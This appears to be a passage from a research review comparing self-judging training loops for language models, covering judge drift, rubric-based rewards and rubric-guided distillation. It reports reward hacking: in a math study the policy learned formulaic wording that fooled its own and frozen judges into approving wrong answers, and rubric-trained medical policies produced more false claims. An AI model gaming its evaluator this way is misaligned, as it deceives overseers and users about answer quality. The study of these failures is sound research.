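Ordinary training raised Llama-3.1-8B's answer quality from 89.9% to 92.2% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 86.6% to 90.1%, but Llama-3.2-3B's fell from 88.6% to 45.4%. Before training, the 3B model's scores agreed with GPT-5's 71.8% of the time, compared with 84.8% for the 8B model.

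To test whether this agreement mattered, the researchers changed some of the 8B model's scores before training. When they corrected some of its mistakes, final quality reached 95.6%. When they added errors, quality hardly changed with initial agreement at about 81%, but fell by 13.3 points with agreement at 72.1%.

They then repeated the runs with a frozen judge. Both versions shared the first update, so any later difference came from whether the judge changed. The first column of changes below is the total minus the later drop.

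| Initial agreement with GPT-5 | Change in round 1, in points | Further change by round 3, changing judge | Further change by round 3, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72.1% | −0.5 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 17.0% | −29.5 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

At 72.1% agreement, nearly all of the damage came after the first update, and only when the judge changed. The faulty scores had made the policy slightly worse, and because the policy was also the judge, the next round's scores were worse too.

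However, the researchers chose at random which correct scores to reverse, so a frozen judge's added mistakes didn't favour any particular kind of answer. This makes them hard for a policy to exploit. Real judges have consistent weaknesses, so freezing one may help less than this experiment suggests.

Agreement with GPT-5 is also an incomplete measure. If 89.9% of the 8B model's answers were good, a judge that passed every answer would have agreed 89.9% of the time, more often than the model did, but would have given the policy no training signal. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that high agreement doesn't guarantee improvement, and that the level of agreement at which training starts to fail depends on the model and task.

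Their remedy keeps a single model but limits how much each update can affect its judging. At the start of each round, they use 16 sample answers to work out which changes to the weights would alter the model's verdicts. They then remove half of that part from every update:

$$\hat{g} = g - \alpha\, Q Q^{\top} g, \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

Here $g$ is the ordinary update direction, and $QQ^{\top}g$ is the part of it that would change the verdicts. With this limit, Llama-3.2-3B ended at 84.4% instead of 45.4%, but the untrained model scored 88.6%, so it would have been better not to train it.

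### A late collapse in mathematics

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. After each solution, the same model was given the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "Yes". A program measured the true accuracy, but training did not use those measurements.

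At first this raised accuracy from about 30% to over 90% in six runs, nearly matching training on the correct answers. Some of the rise probably came from the model learning to present answers in the required format, since it started without any instruction training.

The researchers then continued training long after accuracy had levelled off. The reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed, because the policy had learned wording that made the judge output "Yes" for wrong answers. The solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer or stating that it was the only logical conclusion.

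Accuracy still collapsed when Rentschler and Roberts averaged the scores of the current policy and three frozen models from other developers. It also peaked and then declined when a frozen SmolLM3 or Gemma 3 was the only judge. Freezing the Qwen judge instead of updating it made little difference in their comparison, unlike in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues. The Qwen judge may have been accurate enough on easy mathematics that updating it did little harm, and frozen models also had the weaknesses that the policy eventually exploited.

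Giving the judge some correct answers did prevent the collapse. For a random share of prompts, the researchers put the true answer in the judge's instructions before asking it whether the solution was correct. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge had true answers for 10% of prompts, and declined only slightly when it had them for 1%.

Surprisingly few correct answers were enough. The policy has no information about which prompts have them, so any trick that works on other prompts lowers its reward on these. The reward's scale may also help. A logarithm has no lower limit, so the reward can be very low when the judge gives an answer almost no chance of being correct. The training method doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so large differences in reward produce large updates. Rentschler and Roberts didn't test this explanation, and a reward limited to between 0 and 1 might need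 more correct answers.

They also combined self-judging with known answers to teach a policy to base its answers on the passage, which exact-match scoring doesn't measure. The policy trained on reading-comprehension questions and received one reward for matching the known answer exactly and another when it judged that the passage supported its answer. On a separate test, in which passages contradict common knowledge, it followed the passage 70.4% of the time, compared with 61.8% for exact-match training alone. But its average accuracy on the training tasks was 57.0%, lower than the 62.1% with exact match alone. On DROP, one of the eight datasets, it scored 24.2%, below the untrained model's 33.3%.

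### Policies that write their own criteria

A policy that writes its own criteria could choose easy ones. In *Think-with-Rubrics*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by rewarding the policy for writing rubrics with roughly ten criteria. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, reads an instruction, writes a rubric and then writes a response. A separately trained judge checks the response against the policy's rubric, a rubric supplied with the dataset, or both.

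The policy first learned the format by imitating 5,000 examples from Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the table, "rubric quality" is how accurately a separate Qwen3 judge predicts known preferences using the rubrics each policy wrote.

| Rubric used for the reward | IFEval | IFBench | InFoBench | Average | Rubric quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after imitation) | 61.0 | 19.1 | 79.6 | 53.2 | 71.7 |
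| Supplied | 64.9 | 23.1 | 82.4 | 56.8 | 74.6 |
| Self-written | 64.7 | 25.9 | 81.0 | 57.2 | 68.1 |
| Both | 65.6 | 24.8 | 83.2 | 57.9 | 73.6 |

The self-written rubrics worked about as well as the supplied ones. Their slight lead comes from IFBench, where programs check the responses, so a lenient judge can't explain it. Yu and colleagues explain that this reward taught the policy to follow its own plan. Before reinforcement learning, the policy often wrote down a requirement and then failed to meet it.

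The last column shows that when only self-written rubrics counted, they became worse guides for judging than the original untrained model's rubrics, which scored 71.3. Yu and colleagues take this to mean that the rubrics had become private reminders for the policy rather than good general criteria. It could also be an early sign that the policy was choosing easier criteria. The reward for writing ten criteria doesn't require any of them to be difficult, but the best results came after only about 90 training steps, which may be too few for the policy to learn this.

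In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) train a model that solves mathematics problems and also writes criteria for good reasoning, such as avoiding irrelevant exploration. A separate, frozen judge decides which attempts meet each criterion. A criterion counts only if the correlation between meeting it and getting the right answer is above 0.2.

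Suppose the policy makes four attempts at a problem, and the first two are correct. If the first three attempts check their result, the correlation between checking and being correct is 0.58, so the criterion "checks the result" is kept. If one correct and one incorrect attempt draw a diagram, the correlation is zero, so "draws a diagram" is discarded. A criterion that every attempt meets is also discarded, which removes the incentive to write trivial criteria. The policy receives a reward for the share of its criteria that are kept.

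Training ran for up to 1,500 steps. Compared with rewarding correct answers alone, adding the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 34.8% to 37.5% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 46.6% to 48.8% on GPQA-Diamond. The gains for the 4-billion-parameter model were smaller, and each model did worse on one of the seven tests. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so a gain of 2.7 points means solving less than one extra problem per attempt.

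In another run, Sheng and colleagues removed the reward for correct answers and kept only the reward for meeting the criteria. The policy still improved, whereas one trained on random rewards did not. They conclude that self-written criteria provide a reliable signal without outcome rewards. But according to their formulas, correct answers still determined which criteria counted, so the run doesn't show that a policy can improve using only its own judgement.

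The method also rewards the chain of thought directly, which OpenAI's guidelines advise against. Sheng and colleagues did not test whether this made the reasoning misleading. Medical advice and essays have no correct answer to correlate with, so the method's value for them is unknown, as it is for the methods that use a separate model to revise rubrics during training.

### Giving the judge something the writer can't see

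A model's judgement of its own work should be more useful if the model has information when grading that it lacked when writing. *Rubrics as Rewards* and most other rubric training methods already show the criteria to the grader but not to the policy. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* argues that this makes checking a plan easier than writing one, so even the starting model can grade plans from the policy being trained.

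The task is to write a research plan for a stated goal. The grader evaluates the plan using a goal-specific rubric that the writer never sees. For each criterion, the grader must also indicate whether the relevant part of the plan breaks any general guidelines, such as those against vague proposals and overlooked flaws. The reward is the share of criteria that the plan satisfies. In an ablation, both the rubrics and the guidelines contributed to the improvement from training.

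As with any self-check, hidden criteria help less when the model misunderstands the subject.

### Learning from a rubric without a score

A developer can show the rubric to a copy of the model and train the policy to imitate that copy, instead of using the rubric to score responses. The policy is then not trained to raise a score. Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) developed a method of this kind in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*. It relies on the fact that models do much better when they can read the rubric. Showing the rubric to their four Qwen models increased the share of medical criteria the models met by 43 to 46 percentage points.

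The method starts with two copies of the same model. The student sees only the prompt and writes one response. The teacher, which stays frozen, sees the prompt, the rubric and the student's response so far. At each position in the response, it calculates how probable every possible next token is. Training then moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's by reducing

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\big(\pi_S(\cdot \mid q,\, y_{<t}),\ \pi_T(\cdot \mid q,\, R,\, y_{<t})\big)$$

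where $q$ is the prompt, $R$ the rubric, $y_{<t}$ the response before position $t$, and $T$ its length in tokens. The functions $\pi_S$ and $\pi_T$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities, and $D$ measures how different they are.

For example, suppose the student has begun an answer about a baby's fever, and the rubric requires advice on urgent care. The student might give "call" a 5% probability of being the next word, while the teacher gives it 40%. Training raises the student's probability for "call" at that position. A GRPO reward, in contrast, applies to the whole response and doesn't show where the advice should have been.

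For reasoning models, the researchers leave the chain of thought out of the loss because the teacher sometimes refers to the rubric there. This improved results by 2 to 4 points.

Rezaei and colleagues compared this distillation method with GRPO, which used GPT-4o-mini as its judge during training. Both methods made five passes through RubricHub's medical or science prompts, and GPT-5.4 scored the results. Averaged over four models and two benchmarks per subject, distillation raised medical scores by 6.1 points and GRPO raised them by 5.9. In science, the gains were 4.9 and 4.5. The researchers treat this as a tie because most results come from a single run. GRPO needed about a million calls to the judge for the medical prompts, and distillation needed none.

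With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, GRPO matched distillation on medical prompts for the 7-billion-parameter model (36.7 vs. 36.8) and beat it on science prompts (39.2 vs. 35.9). *OPD Before RL* (2026) also found that distillation from a teacher with the rubric did worse than GRPO-style training on rubric scores on all three of its benchmarks. It recommends distillation first, followed by reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) proposes a variant in which a model first learns to write the rubrics that the teacher will see.

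The student recovers only about 20% of the teacher's advantage in medicine and 11% in science. The shortfall is partly unavoidable, because a rubric often contains facts that the student lacks. If the rubric gives the right dose as 150 mEq, the teacher will assign a high probability to that number, but the student, which can't see the rubric, may learn only to state some specific dose.

That could lead to more false statements, and an audit of the 7-billion-parameter medical policies did find more. A language model extracted the factual claims from each policy's HealthBench responses and checked them. The last column is the product of the other two.

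| Policy | Claims per response | Share that were false | False claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.8 | 30.5% | 4.8 |
| After distillation | 25.8 | 35.1% | 9.1 |
| After GRPO | 38.4 | 45.1% | 17.3 |

Distillation was much less harmful than GRPO with a weak judge, but it still nearly doubled the number of false claims. Incomplete rubrics therefore remain a problem even without a score. The teacher tries to satisfy whatever the rubric contains, and RubricHub's medical rubrics put about 90% of their weight on things to include. Rezaei and colleagues treat the audit only as supporting evidence because a model did all the checking.

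Distillation seems to hold up better than GRPO in long runs. For the 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO lost 1.3 points in medicine and 2.7 in science between its best and last checkpoints. Distillation was still improving at the end in medicine and stayed within 0.8 points of its best in science. The frozen teacher gives the student a fixed target, so the student has nothing further to exploit once it matches the teacher.

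### What the stable loops have in common

Most of the loops that kept working had some source of information besides the policy's scores for its own answers. The ordinary loop that Zhu and colleagues tested had no such source, yet over three rounds it improved Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, though it ruined Llama-3.2-3B. Some loops were also tested better than others.

| Training loop | Judge during training | Outside information | Length of training | How the gain was measured |
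|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, ordinary loop | Current policy | None | Three rounds | GPT-5 |
| Rentschler and Roberts, with some answers | Current policy | True answers on 1% or 10% of prompts | Long past peak accuracy | Program |
| Yu and colleagues, self-written rubrics | Separate trained judge | Examples from Gemini | About 90 steps | Programs on two benchmarks, a judge on the third |
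| Sheng and colleagues | Separate frozen judge | Correct answers | Up to 1,500 steps | Correct answers |
| Rezaei and colleagues | None | A rubric for each prompt | Five passes through the data | GPT-5.4 |

The evidence is strongest for correct answers. Rentschler and Roberts ran the same loop with and without them, long enough for the version without them to fail, but they tested only one small model on one set of easy problems. The longer runs by Sheng and colleagues are consistent with this result, although every version they ran used correct answers in some way.

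The evidence for using a separate or frozen judge is mixed. In one study, freezing the judge prevented most of the later damage, but in another, the policy learned to fool frozen judges and a panel of four models. Yu and colleagues' separate judge remained reliable for 90 steps, which is encouraging, but the run was too short to show that the loop is stable.

Early stopping would have prevented the collapse in mathematics, but only because a program could detect when accuracy peaked. The reward was still rising at that point. For medical advice or essays, a team would need experts to judge a sample of responses to find when quality peaked. The 1% result suggests that the sample might not need to be large, but none of these studies tested this on a task without a single correct answer.
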